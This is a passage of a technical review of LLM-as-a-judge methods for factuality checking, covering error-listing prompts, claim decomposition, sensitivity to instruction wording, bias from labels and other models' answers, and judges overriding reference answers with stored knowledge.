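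These results differ from earlier ones, in which two or three examples often lowered scores. Luo and colleagues' 2024 study mostly tested open models that could barely do the task, and Qi and colleagues used a test that required two separate judgements. Seo and colleagues used more examples, wrote out the reasoning and included every label, but no experiment has varied these features one at a time.

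### Asking for a list of errors

A judge can answer a yes-or-no question from a first impression. An alternative is to ask it to list every error in the text. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, built a benchmark for this task from 1,405 summaries, whose errors people had described in plain sentences. In an invented example, a summary says that Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin, both 39, landed on the Moon on July 16, 1969. A complete answer would say that the source gives Armstrong's age as 38 and that July 16 was the launch date, with the landing four days later.

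GPT-4o matched each model's list against the human list. When the researchers checked this step by hand, 95% of GPT-4o's matches were correct, and it had found 92% of the matches that people made. Precision, recall and F1 are calculated here over individual errors, not whole summaries. The table compares five prompt designs on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B.

| Design | Average F1 | F1 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
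|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Few-shot | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Chain of thought | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Single facts, checked one at a time | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Yes-or-no verdict, then a list if the answer is "inconsistent" | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly by increasing the share of errors found. Claude found 26% of the errors with the zero-shot prompt and 67% with chain of thought, but its precision fell from 78% to 66%. Free reasoning also worked better than a fixed procedure of splitting the summary into facts and checking each one.

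Asking for a yes-or-no verdict first lowered accuracy because the models passed too many faulty summaries and never looked for the errors in them. Peisakhovsky and colleagues then asked only for a list of errors and counted a summary as inconsistent if the list had at least one entry. The resulting verdicts had a higher F1 score than those the models gave when asked directly. A developer who needs only a verdict may therefore do better by asking for a list of errors.

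However, the direct question caused fewer false alarms. Because 80% of the summaries in this benchmark contain errors, it favors judges that flag more summaries, so the advantage over the direct question might not hold in a system whose answers are mostly correct.

A prompt that presumes errors has a similar drawback. When the researchers gave models only inconsistent summaries and told them so, the models found slightly more errors but also listed more false ones, and average F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.62. The models also did not always follow instructions about what to count as an error. The prompt told them to examine only facts in the summary, but a common false alarm was information that the summary had left out. The errors they missed most often were details that were true but absent from the source.

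### Splitting a text into parts

Splitting makes each question easier but requires more correct answers. Suppose a judge catches an unsupported fact with probability t and wrongly flags a supported one with probability f, independently for each fact. For a claim with k facts:

Chance of passing a fully supported claim = (1 − f)^k

Chance of catching a claim with one unsupported fact = 1 − (1 − t)(1 − f)^(k − 1)

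If a judge flags 80% of unsupported facts and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones, its balanced accuracy on single facts is 87.5%. If its errors are independent, it passes 81% of four-fact claims that are fully supported and catches 83% of those with one unsupported fact, for a balanced accuracy of 82%. Splitting these claims into facts would therefore improve accuracy only if the judge scored below 82% on whole claims. If the judge wrongly flagged 10% of supported facts, because short facts lost the context that made them clear, balanced accuracy on the four-fact claims would fall to about 76%.

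In tests, splitting claims into separate facts has not reliably made evaluators more accurate. *MiniCheck* split claims into two to four facts each and passed a claim only if the document supported all of them. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, while some specialised verifiers improved and others got worse. Because the extra calls multiplied time and cost by two to four, the paper advises against splitting until it brings a clear benefit.

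*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that a way of splitting claims that helps one verifier does not reliably help another, so how finely to split depends on the verifier. Across datasets, verifiers and degrees of splitting, a verifier's accuracy rose and fell with its average confidence. The researchers therefore used confidence to decide how finely to split, without needing labelled examples. Because this correlation is between averages over many verdicts, it does not show that a single confident verdict can be trusted.

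*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compares checking each part of a claim against its own evidence with checking every part against the same evidence for the whole claim. Splitting the claim improved accuracy only when each part had its own evidence. With shared evidence, splitting did not help on two of the datasets, MMM-Fact and COVID-Fact, and could make verdicts worse. A retrieval system that splits answers into facts should therefore also search for evidence on each fact.

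Checking sentence by sentence is a milder form of splitting, which researchers introduced in 2023 to handle long summaries. A sentence can be unclear on its own, for example if it begins with "she". But adding the preceding sentences to the prompt did not affect performance in a small initial test for *TofuEval*, so the researchers left them out.

### Showing the judge how the answerer reasoned

Many current models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a developer can include that reasoning in the judge's prompt. It might help the judge spot a mistake, or it might make a wrong answer more persuasive. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested both possibilities with ten judges in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. The judges had no source document and gave a verdict without writing any reasoning of their own.

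In one test, Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and got only 23.2% right. Each judge assessed the answers first without and then with Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The researchers report agreement, the share of verdicts that match the truth. The balanced accuracies in the table are calculated from their counts of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers.

| Judge | Agreement, answer only | Agreement, with reasoning | Balanced accuracy, answer only | Balanced accuracy, with reasoning |
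|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% | 33.2% | 67.4% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 74.0% | 79.2% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% | 76.2% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 84.0% | 80.9% | 74.2% |

Weak judges became far too lenient when they were shown the answerer's reasoning. Qwen3-8B accepted 88% of the answers, up from 58% without the reasoning. When asked who the girl was in the music video for Green Day's "21 Guns", for example, the answerer placed the song on the wrong album and then argued plausibly for the wrong person. A judge that doesn't know which album the song is on has little reason to object, because each step fits the one before.

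Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use the reasoning as evidence. Attaching the reasoning raised Claude's agreement by 8 points but lowered its balanced accuracy. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 29% to 8%, while the share of correct answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%. Agreement still rose because most of the answers were wrong. A judge that rejected everything would have scored 76.8%. Of the four judges in the table, only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved on both agreement and balanced accuracy.

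On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the opposite mix of answers made the weak judge look more accurate than it was. Qwen3-8B had answered 94% of the problems correctly, and as a judge it accepted 99% of the answers once it was shown the reasoning. Its agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, mostly because it almost stopped rejecting answers.

The researchers then inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, without changing the answers. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers with the original reasoning, 39.2% when the statements came at the end, and 18.4% when they came at the beginning. Most judges accepted even fewer answers when the statements were false, but adding more false statements did not consistently lower acceptance further. The insertions did not affect whether the answers were right, so the judges were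 partly grading how the reasoning read.

Polished reasoning could mislead even the strong judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the answers and reasoning, every judge accepted more answers than it did without the reasoning. It is safer to leave the answerer's reasoning out of a small judge's prompt. For a large judge, it is worth comparing prompts with and without the reasoning on labelled answers. The experiment did not test judges that do their own reasoning before giving a verdict, which might be better at resisting persuasive reasoning.

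### Judges that reason by default

Models trained to reason before answering don't need a prompt that tells them to think step by step. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tests how much this reasoning improves accuracy and whether a better prompt helps further. Judges had to mark the exact words in a text that the source did not support. The benchmark has 6,461 texts from six tasks, including summaries, translations and biographies. The table gives F1 for the marked words, averaged over the six tasks.

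| Judge | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning on, tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.425 | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.298 | 0.442 | 0.446 |

Reasoning made a large difference to both GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B, while tuning the prompt made almost none on average. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B often marked words in texts that contained no errors, and reasoning greatly reduced these false alarms. Reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's scores on all six tasks but made Qwen3-4B slightly worse on biographies and translations, although Huang and Lane write that it helped every model on every task. They also report a gain for Olmo 3, but they compared two separately trained models, so the difference in training could explain it.

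A program tuned the prompts by searching for better instructions and examples. It had only five labelled texts for each combination of dataset and task, which may be too few. Tuning left the average flat, but it raised GPT-5-mini's F1 on summaries from 0.495 to 0.532 and lowered it on biographies from 0.525 to 0.476. A larger tuning set might keep the gains without the losses.

Examples can still help models that reason by default. o1 gained 3.3 points from Seo and colleagues' few-shot prompt. On the LLM-AggreFact claims, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 gained 6.2 points, but o3-mini gained less than one. These models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may need less guidance.

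Some judges can do without written reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares judges that explain themselves first with judges that give only a verdict. On its harder questions, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent without an explanation, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed as consistent or improved slightly. The study measures consistency in judging generally, so it is only indirect evidence about factual accuracy. Training can also remove the need for written reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter judge that Seo and colleagues fine-tuned to answer with or without a chain of thought scored 83.8 on CLEARFACTS both ways. They still found the reasoning useful because it lets people find the judge's mistakes.

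A judge cannot work out by reasoning which definition of an error its user has in mind. The prompt still has to state that definition, as Valjakka and colleagues' comparison of two criteria showed.

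## Does rewording an instruction change the verdict?

Rewording an instruction sometimes changes the verdict, even when the meaning stays the same. For example, a judge asked about the same statement with "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" sometimes answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other. In the broadest test so far, rewording changed about 6% of yes-or-no factuality verdicts beyond what random noise would explain. Ratings on a five-point scale appear to be less stable.

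### Stability and accuracy

A judge is stable if its verdicts stay the same when the instruction's wording changes. A stable judge can still be wrong. For example, if half the statements are false, a judge that calls every statement true is stable but right only half the time.

Accuracy can also stay the same while individual verdicts change. Suppose rewording an instruction changes a judge's yes-or-no verdict on 30 of 250 statements. Each change makes a wrong verdict right or a right verdict wrong. If there are 15 of each, accuracy is the same under both wordings, so comparing only the accuracy scores would not reveal that 12% of the verdicts changed.

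Instability does put a ceiling on accuracy. If a share f of yes-or-no verdicts changes between two wordings, then

Average accuracy over the two wordings ≤ 1 − f/2

In this example, the average cannot exceed 94%, even if the judge is right on every statement where its verdict stays the same.

### Measuring the effect of rewording

*JudgeSense*, the benchmark that tests whether verdicts stay the same when an instruction is reworded, first appeared in April 2026, and its developers have since rebuilt it. The factuality test has 250 statements, half of them accurate, from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. The judge gets no source document, so the test covers only judgements about facts in the world.

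The developers wrote five wordings of the instruction. All five ask for "YES" if the statement is correct and "NO" if it is not. Each statement appears under two of the five wordings, and the judge receives each of these two prompts twice. The repeats are needed because a model can answer an identical prompt differently from one run to the next. This can happen even at a temperature of zero, a setting that removes deliberate randomness from the choice of each token. The benchmark's main measure subtracts this noise:

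ΔJSS = agreement across wordings − agreement on the identical prompt

The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of statements on which the two wordings produce the same verdict. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same verdict under both wordings on 221 of the 250 statements, an agreement of 0.884. When it received an identical prompt again, its agreement was 0.998. Rewording therefore lowered this judge's agreement by about 11 points, almost none of which is due to noise.

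The developers tested 25 judges from eight companies, and 24 gave answers on factuality that were repeatable enough to include. Rewording the instruction caused an average drop of 0.057. The table gives results for nine of the judges.

| Judge | Agreement across wordings | Agreement on identical prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.980 | 0.992 | −0.012 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (0731) | 0.888 | 0.900 | −0.012 |
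| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.976 | 0.992 | −0.016 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.956 | 1.000 | −0.044 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.852 | 0.912 | −0.060 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.888 | 0.930 | −0.042 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.952 | 0.996 | −0.044 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.884 | 0.998 | −0.114 |
| Magistral Small | 0.804 | 0.944 | −0.140 |

Gemma 4 31B and this version of DeepSeek V4 Flash had the smallest losses from rewording, and Magistral Small had the largest. The average loss is clearly above 0.02, the smallest that the developers consider meaningful, even when they allow for similarities between models from the same company. They set that threshold after seeing the first judge's results, so it is not an independent standard.

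### Why a noisy judge can look stable

Gemma and DeepSeek have the same score in the table, but Gemma's verdicts were more consistent. They differed between wordings on 2% of the statements, compared with 11% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's score is small partly because its verdicts also differed on 10% of prompts repeated word for word, which left less agreement for rewording to reduce.

The arithmetic for a single statement shows how noise hides sensitivity to wording. Let p be the probability that the judge answers "YES" under the first wording and q the probability under the second. The expected results are:

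Agreement across wordings = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Agreement on the identical prompt = ½ × [p² + (1 − p)² + q² + (1 − q)²]

Difference = −(p − q)²

Suppose a judge always answers "YES" to the first wording and "NO" to the second. Then p = 1 and q = 0, and the difference is −1, the largest possible effect of rewording. If a noisier judge answers "YES" 60% of the time to the first wording and 40% to the second, the difference is only −0.04. Its verdicts still depend on the wording and are less repeatable, but the measured effect is 25 times smaller.

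For this reason, the developers do not interpret a difference when agreement on the identical prompt is below 0.90. This rule excluded one factuality result, for Qwen3.8 27B, whose agreement was 0.852. About 11% of its responses contained no readable verdict, and the benchmark counts these as disagreements.

Noise also complicates the comparison of model sizes. Qwen3 32B's verdicts agreed more across wordings than Qwen3 8B's did, but agreement on the identical prompt rose almost as much, so little of the gain can be attributed to lower sensitivity to wording. Compared with repeating the identical prompt, rewording it reduced agreement by 0.060, 0.042 and 0.044 at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The developers conclude that size does not predict stability within this family. That may understate the benefit of size, because the two smaller models were noisier and noise makes the measured reduction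 smaller. The differences between the three reductions are also well within the margin of error.

The clearest example comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, which the developers ran as a judge in two ways. They first called it directly, with one statement per prompt and a temperature of zero. They then ran it in an agent harness, the software that manages a model's prompts and actions when it works as an agent. The harness sent statements in batches of fifty, and the developers could not set the temperature.

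| How Haiku 4.5 ran | Agreement across wordings | Agreement on identical prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 0.956 | 1.000 | −0.044 |
| Agent harness | 0.900 | 0.910 | −0.010 |

The measured effect of rewording fell by more than three-quarters, even though the share of verdicts that differed between wordings rose from 4.4% to 10%. A developer who looked only at the measured effect would conclude that the harness had made the judge more stable. The experiment does not show whether the batches, the temperature or something else in the harness caused the extra noise.

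### What the developers withdrew

The first version of *JudgeSense* reported much lower stability. Each of the nine judges it tested gave the same answer to both prompts in only about 63% of the factuality pairs. One of the five wordings asked whether the response contained errors, so "NO" meant that it was accurate. In the other four, "NO" meant that it was inaccurate. A judge that answered both kinds of question correctly therefore gave opposite answers, which the score counted as a disagreement.

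Four of the ten possible pairs of wordings include the reversed one. If the pairs were equally common, a perfectly consistent judge would have scored 0.60. The nine judges scored almost exactly that before the developers removed six pairs that a model had classified as not equivalent. Unrelated models are unlikely to be equally unstable, and the developers took the near-identical scores as a sign that the benchmark was flawed.

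The developers withdrew these figures and removed the reversed wording. They also withdrew the perfect stability scores that most judges had received when choosing between two texts. The correct text had always come first, so a judge could get a perfect score by always choosing the first one. A later version, which tested only three Anthropic models, had suggested that the task matters more than the choice of judge. The developers withdrew that claim too, because the models' similarity explained the result.

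The current version still includes no OpenAI models, and all the prompts are in English. No independent rater has checked that the five wordings are equivalent, so some changes of verdict may be reasonable responses to a difference in meaning. For example, "factually correct" might set a slightly different standard from "accurate". Each pair of wordings appears with different statements, so the results cannot show which wording is the most stable.

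### Judging with a document or a reference answer

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, fill several of these gaps. Their five judges included GPT-4o and an open OpenAI model. Claude 3 Opus wrote four new versions of each original instruction, and three people rated whether each pair of versions asked for the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, which suggests close but not perfect equivalence.

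Two of the tests concern factuality. In the correctness test, judges rated how well an answer matched a reference answer. In the groundedness test, they rated whether an answer followed from supplied evidence. Both used a scale from 1 to 5 and a temperature close to zero. The table gives agreement across the five wordings as Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

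| Judge | Correctness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.69 |

When Subasic and colleagues sent an identical prompt five times, agreement averaged 0.89. Rewording therefore reduced agreement substantially for most judges, but hardly at all for GPT-oss-120B on correctness or Kimi-K2.5 on groundedness. Agreement among people who rated answers with the same reworded instructions was 0.80, although this includes tasks unrelated to factuality.

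These numbers probably overstate how often a yes-or-no verdict would change. Fleiss' kappa counts a move from 4 to 5 as a full disagreement, just like a move from 1 to 5, but a yes-or-no verdict would change only if the rating crossed the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

Small shifts in ratings can still change how models rank. Subasic and colleagues had one judge rate four models' answers to questions from SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension dataset, under each of the five wordings. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. On average, 43% of the ranking positions differed between two wordings. Slight changes in the ratings could reorder the models if their answers were nearly equal in quality, and a leaderboard based on one wording would not show this uncertainty.

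Average agreement with people barely reflected such changes. On three other datasets, mostly of conversations, the correlation with human ratings was at most 0.02 lower under the original wording than under the best one. Similarity in meaning between two wordings did not predict how consistently judges rated answers under them, and no wording was best on every dataset. A developer therefore can't identify a reliable wording just by reading it.

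### Labels attached to an answer

A prompt can also change in ways unrelated to the instruction. For example, a program might add an answer's author or date. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested how such labels affected six judges. Its factual test used 100 pairs of answers to questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The judges chose the better answer in each pair, considering correctness and clarity.

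The researchers added a made-up date to each answer. In one version, they labeled the first answer "written recently (in 2025)" and the second "a long time ago (in 1950)". In the other, they swapped the labels and left the answers unchanged. GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the recent date, and Llama 3 70B chose it 37 points more often.

Across all types of label, the average shift on these questions was about 18 points, and the largest was 51. Labels about education and the author's age also influenced the judges. GPT-4o chose an answer 18 points more often when the labels attributed it to an expert and the other answer to an unknown source. Gender labels had little effect, and ethnicity labels had no consistent effect. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in these net figures, so the share of individual verdicts that changed could be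 larger.

Judges rarely mentioned the labels when they explained their choices. GPT-4o never mentioned the date, although the date changed many of its verdicts. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B mentioned the date in about half of their explanations, but it influenced them about as strongly. A judge's explanations therefore don't reliably show whether a label affected it.

A real date can be useful evidence, though Marioriyad and colleagues treat all the labels as irrelevant. For example, a medical answer from 1950 is more likely to be outdated than one from 2025. Their experiment shows that judges use such information even when it is false. The researchers could not measure how much accuracy the judges lose, because they did not identify which answer in each pair was more factual.

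### Other models' answers

In some systems, several models discuss a question before one of them gives a final answer, and a judge of that answer may also see the discussion. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, measured the effect of such context on ratings by having judges rate the same answer with and without other responses in the prompt. The questions came from TruthfulQA, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, which all have known answers. The judges rated truthfulness from 1 to 5 without a reference answer. The added responses were simulated opinions from six named people, who all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or were evenly split.

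The researchers fitted a statistical model with one coefficient, γ, for each judge. A positive γ means that ratings rose when the six people were right and fell when they were wrong, and a negative γ means the reverse. When all six were right, the odds of a rating above any given level were multiplied by e^γ. On TruthfulQA, γ was +0.637 for Mistral 7B, so its odds of a higher rating almost doubled, and −0.327 for Gemma 2 9B, so its odds fell by 28%. GPT-4o (−0.096) and GPT-5.4-mini (−0.172) also had negative values, while Qwen2.5 7B was close to zero on TruthfulQA but positive on the other two datasets.

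The model does not account for whether the rated answer matches the six opinions, so a positive γ does not mean that a judge agrees with the majority. The same discussion can raise one judge's ratings and lower another's, so two developers who evaluate the same system with different judges could reach different conclusions about whether discussion improved its answers. Guerra and colleagues recommend comparing ratings made with and without the discussion.

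They also checked whether the judges could recognise answers known to be correct. Without a reference answer, the four open judges gave these answers a 4 or 5 only 73.3% of the time. With a reference, they did so 97.5% of the time. Much of that gain may come from simple matching, because the rated answer was identical to the reference. The 73.3% figure shows that making these judges more stable would not by itself make them accurate.

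### What a user can do

Running the same prompt several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random noise. If a judge gives its usual verdict with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the majority of three runs matches that verdict with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This raises 90% to 97%, but 55% only to 57%. Even eleven runs would raise the 55% only to 63%. Extra runs therefore help most when the judge is already fairly consistent.

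*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model chose between the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 varied tasks, only three of which tested knowledge. At a temperature of 1, an average of 13.6% of choices differed from the judge's most common choice for that task, but on the knowledge tasks the average was under 5%. Lowering the temperature to zero reduced the overall average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The order of the two answers varied between runs, so some of this instability may come from a bias toward the first or second answer.

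On average, it took three runs to match the 50-run majority 90% of the time and 11 runs to match it 95% of the time. But repetition doesn't remove the effect of wording. When Yagubyan used a second wording with the same meaning, the majority choice changed in 5 of 20 cases. A user with a fixed budget may therefore learn more by spreading the runs over several wordings than by repeating one.

Subasic and colleagues found that ratings averaged over five wordings correlated with human ratings at 0.54 or 0.55 on their three datasets, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single wording. They did not compare this with five runs of one wording, so part of the gain may come from repetition alone. To reduce the number of calls, they trained a small classifier to predict which ratings needed more than one wording. It cut the average from five calls to about two and reproduced 86% of the decisions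 that all five wordings would have given.

The verdict format should stay the same across wordings, so that "YES" always means the same thing. A response with no readable verdict should count as a separate outcome. A two-way verdict changes less often than a rating when the instruction is reworded. When *JudgeSense* reduced five-point ratings of coherence to "high" and "low", the average effect of rewording fell from 0.181 to 0.074. Some of that drop occurs only because a two-way verdict hides smaller changes in the judge's assessment.

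These checks are best run in the same software that will run the judge, because Haiku's results changed so much inside the harness. The prompt should leave out labels and other models' answers unless the judge needs them.

Disagreement between wordings can also show which verdicts a person should review. Llama 3.1 8B gave different verdicts under the two wordings on 29 of the 250 statements, so on average each wording was wrong on 14.5 of them. Reviewing those 29 would correct about one error for every two statements read, but would miss the errors the judge makes under both wordings.

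## How does knowledge from pretraining affect the verdict?

Knowledge from pretraining can help or harm a model's verdicts. In world-fact judgement, the judge has only its stored knowledge to rely on. When a judge checks claims against a source, it still needs some of that knowledge. Suppose that, according to the source, a flight left Heathrow at noon. To accept the claim "The flight left London at noon", the judge must have learned that Heathrow is in London. But a judge with knowledge of Heathrow may also accept "The flight left Britain's busiest airport at noon", although the source contains nothing about how busy the airport is. GPT-4o accepted additions of this kind on FHSumBench.

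When the source or reference answer contradicts what a judge model learned in pretraining, the model may rely on its own knowledge even if it should follow that text.

### Replacing the reference with a false answer

Lee and colleagues measured this with about 3,450 questions from four datasets: NQ-Open (web searches), PopQA (facts about people and things), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (questions whose answers may change over time). Each question had a true reference answer, and they added a false one. GPT-4o wrote two candidate answers, one matching each reference, so each question has four combinations of reference and candidate.

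For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the true reference is Shere Khan and the false one is Bing Russell, an American actor. The table shows the pairings for this example, but its percentages are the share of correct verdicts on all the NQ-Open questions. Each false reference is a random answer of the same type as the true one, such as another person's name.

| Reference | Candidate | Correct verdict | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B, thinking version | GPT-5 |
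|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct | 94.5 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 97.1 |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect | 91.7 | 88.7 | 83.6 | 92.6 |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct | 26.8 | 50.6 | 98.2 | 98.7 |

The main measure is the reference-polarity accuracy gap (RPAG):

RPAG = accuracy with true references − accuracy with false references

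Each accuracy is the average over the two candidates. Qwen3-30B's accuracy is 98.5% with true references and 69.7% with false ones, a drop of 28.9 points when calculated before rounding. The drop is 37.3 points for GPT-4o and only 2.8 for GPT-5. For the thinking version of Qwen3-30B, which reasons before answering, the main results report a drop of 7.2 points, but the four percentages in the table give 7.9.

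Most of GPT-4o's loss of accuracy comes from rejecting answers that match the false reference, which it did 73% of the time. When prompted to reason about Bing Russell before giving a verdict, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan. It then marked the answer that matched the reference wrong.

A human marker might also suspect a mistake in an answer key that names an actor as Mowgli's enemy. Lee and colleagues still count the rejection as an error, but they also had GPT-5 write more plausible false references, such as one goalkeeper's name in place of another's. They kept only those that all 13 judges considered wrong. On NQ-Open, the loss fell to 13.0 points for GPT-4o, 5.8 for Qwen3-30B and 1.2 for GPT-5. These figures are probably a better guide to ordinary mistakes in answer keys. On SciQ, however, the loss with plausible false references was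 still 22.0 points for GPT-4o and 19.1 for Qwen3-30B.

### When stored knowledge overrides the text

In another test, Lee and colleagues took questions where a judge's answer differed from the true reference, and used the judge's answer as the reference instead. The accuracy gap almost disappeared. They conclude that judges can follow a reference that agrees with the judges' own knowledge.

This result also shows that disagreement alone does not cause the failures. On these questions, the original reference contradicted the judge's answer, yet the judge followed both references about equally well. This is probably because judges have only weak knowledge about questions they get wrong. Some disagreements were also slight. For example, when a question asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, the reference was "separationism" and GPT-4o answered "secularism".

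Every judge also lost more accuracy when the false reference was a very well-known person than when it was an obscure one. A model can easily rule out Dwayne Johnson as the lead in *The Elephant Man*, but it has less information for rejecting an obscure name. The gap was also larger for facts that never change than for those that change quickly, perhaps because models learn stable facts more firmly.

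Earlier question-answering experiments suggest that a source's wording and length also matter. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2024) compared texts that agreed with a model's knowledge (e.g. "bigos is a stew", which is true), texts that contradicted it ("bigos is a cake") and texts about invented things ("Zorg is a stew"). Models scored almost perfectly on simple statements about invented things, so their errors on the contradictory texts came from stored knowledge rather than poor reading.

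GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral mostly followed plain statements that contradicted their knowledge, although GPT-4 did so with only one of its two prompts. They did much worse with hypothetical statements. A text that says only that bigos could have been a cake doesn't answer the question "What is bigos?", but the models often answered from memory. A judge could make the same mistake with a source that describes forecasts or possibilities. *Harnessing the Unseen* found that when the context conflicted with stored knowledge, models were more likely to rely on stored knowledge if the context was longer, which could affect judges of long documents.

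### Larger models and better prompts

Larger models did not reliably have a smaller gap. With random false references on NQ-Open, Qwen2.5 judges lost 23.7 points at 7 billion parameters, 30.4 at 32 billion and 24.2 at 72 billion. Qwen3 judges lost 23.7 points at 4 billion and 28.9 at 30 billion. Llama 3.1 judges lost 30.8 points at 8 billion and 27.6 at 70 billion. A larger model may follow instructions better but also have more knowledge that conflicts with the reference.

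The thinking versions of Qwen3 are an exception to this pattern. With random false references, the larger model lost less accuracy than the smaller one on all four datasets, including 13.8 points versus 40.0 on SciQ. Larger size may therefore help a judge that reasons before its verdict, though this evidence comes from only one pair of models.

Lee and colleagues also tried four changes to the prompt, on GPT-4o alone. In the "direct" prompt, they told the judge to base its verdict only on the reference. The few-shot prompt included solved examples with false references. Self-consistency takes the majority verdict from several chains of thought. The table gives the loss of accuracy in points.

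| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | PopQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 27.1 |
| Direct | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 18.5 |
| Few-shot | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 25.9 |
| Chain of thought | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 15.7 |
| Chain of thought with self-consistency | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 16.7 |

The direct instruction helped on every dataset but left a large gap. Chain of thought reduced the loss for plausible false references and increased it for random ones, except on PopQA. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had explicitly overruled the reference based on its own knowledge. Reasoning gives a judge more opportunity both to compare the candidate with the reference and to detect that the reference is false.

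### Does post-training control the use of stored knowledge?

One version of Qwen3-30B lost four times as much accuracy as the other, although both have the same number of parameters and presumably the same pretraining. They differ in post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or a reasoning model, so pretraining alone probably doesn't determine how much a model's knowledge affects its verdict.

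The thinking version also writes out its reasoning, so the comparison does not separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning at the time of the verdict. GPT-4o's results suggest that asking a model to reason is not enough by itself. It may also need training to use its reasoning to follow the task.

On SciQ with random false references, the ordinary Qwen3-4B accepted 18% of candidates that matched the reference and 9% of true candidates that did not. The thinking version accepted 93% and 76%, respectively. The ordinary version behaved as if a candidate had to agree with both the reference and the model's own knowledge, while the thinking version behaved as if either were enough. Post-training changed the kind of error much more than the total loss, which was 44.3 points for the ordinary version and 40.0 for the thinking one.

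Tests of models before and after instruction tuning provide more direct evidence. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, asked models about facts they had learned and gave them a text that contradicted those facts. Before tuning, Pythia-6.9B gave the remembered answer 87% of the time and the text's answer 5% of the time. After tuning on the Tulu instruction dataset, it gave the remembered answer 18% of the time and the text's answer 78% of the time. OLMo-7B also shifted toward the text, giving the text's answer 39% of the time before tuning and 72% after.

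Tuning data also affects how well a model answers from a source or from memory. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, tuned the same three base models on 29,000 examples, either with or without relevant passages. Tuning with passages raised accuracy by 12 to 21 points on questions whose passages contradicted common knowledge, but lowered it when the models had to answer from memory. A developer may therefore want one judge for checking claims against a source and another for checking them against world knowledge. However, these experiments tested only question answering, and a judge also has to compare a candidate answer with the source.

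### Do stronger models still have the problem?

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge on 50 answers. GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. If "correct" and "incorrect" were about equally common, GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators on roughly five answers, while the annotators disagreed with each other on two or three. The sample is therefore too small to show much about how often stored knowledge changes a verdict.

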